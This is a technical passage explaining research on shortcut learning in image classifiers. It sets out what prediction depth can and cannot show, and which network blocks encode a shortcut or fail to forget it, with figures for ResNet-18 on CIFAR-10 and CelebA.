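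These experiments support using an unexpectedly low depth as a warning that a network may rely on a shortcut. They don't show that the early layers make the decision. A low depth can also be harmless. MNIST digits, for example, settle early because they are easy to tell apart.

Murali and colleagues also prove a result that links depth to usable information, but it needs an assumption about how well the depths separate. There must be layers L ≤ K and a fraction ψ below one half such that

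- at least 1 − ψ of the images with the shortcut have a depth of L or less, and
- at least 1 − ψ of the images without it have a depth greater than K.

With some technical assumptions, this implies that a convolutional network can extract at least as much usable information from the data with the shortcut as from the data without it. For example, with ψ = 0.2, 80 percent of the first group would have to settle by layer 16 and 80 percent of the second after layer 60.

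A difference between the mean depths is not enough to satisfy the assumption. Suppose every X-ray settled at either layer 4 or layer 88. Mean depths of 53.43 with the drain and 75.33 without it would then imply that 41 percent of the images with the drain settled at layer 4, compared with 15 percent of those without it. Most images in both groups would settle at layer 88, so no choice of L and K would satisfy the assumption, even though the means differ by 22 layers. Even where the assumption holds, the result compares two datasets and doesn't identify the layer where the decision is made.

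### Which parts of the network produce the errors

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked which parts of a network must learn from data with a shortcut before the network fails on data without it. They divided each network into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5, with the final linear layer as block 5. They then trained two networks side by side, with some blocks shared between them. For example, the first four blocks might learn only from clean images, while the last two learned from images with the shortcut.

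One of their shortcuts was a small handwritten digit in the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. In the clean data the digit was random, and in the skewed data it nearly always matched the class. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet misclassified 4.3 percent of the clean test images after fine-tuning on the clean data and 25.3 percent after fine-tuning on the skewed data, so the shortcut raised the error rate by 21 percentage points.

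Tsoy and Konstantinov divided this loss among the blocks in two ways. Encoding is the share of the loss that disappears if the early blocks learn from clean data and the rest from skewed data. Forgetting is the share that remains if the early blocks learn from skewed data and the rest from clean data. The table shows how many percentage points each share grows with each block added to the early group. It includes a second shortcut, in which a person's gender predicts their hair color in photographs of faces (CelebA).

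| ResNet-18 | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, digit | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, gender | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting, digit | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, gender | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

For the digit, the encoding shares of blocks 0 to 3 add up to about 85 percent. The error rate is therefore only about 7.5 percent when those blocks learn from clean data and blocks 4 and 5 learn from skewed data. Blocks 4 and 5 can't easily use a digit that the earlier blocks don't make available.

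No single block accounted for the whole loss in any of the networks. Training only block 3 of the ResNet-18 on clean data removed 46 percent of the loss from the digit, and training only block 4 removed 66 percent. The figures for all six blocks add up to 144 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent when the shortcut has to pass through several blocks, because disrupting any one of them prevents some of the same errors.

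The location also depends on the shortcut and the network. In a small vision transformer, blocks 1 and 2 accounted for about 80 percent of the encoding of the digit, but block 4 accounted for most of the encoding of gender. The location of forgetting varied less. The final layer accounted for 67 to 88 percent of forgetting in the main comparison of four architectures and three datasets.

This is compatible with the low prediction depths that Murali and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things on different images. Prediction depth shows how early a neighbor vote settles on the network's answer for images that contain the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov measure which blocks have to learn from skewed data for errors to appear on images where the shortcut is useless. A white patch can dominate the distances after one layer, so the vote settles there. But the network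 fails on characters without the patch only if its later layers rely on the patch and make poor use of the strokes.

One of Tsoy and Konstantinov's comparisons shows this even more clearly, although they didn't compute neighbor votes. Two ResNet-18 networks shared blocks 0 to 4, all trained on skewed data, and differed only in the final layer. The network whose final layer was also trained on skewed data misclassified 25.3 percent of the clean test images. The one whose final layer was trained on clean data misclassified about 9 percent, according to the table. Each image has the same representations in both networks up to the final layer, so it also has the same neighbors and votes. Yet the networks give different answers for many of the images, so the trace up to that point can't show which answer either network will give.
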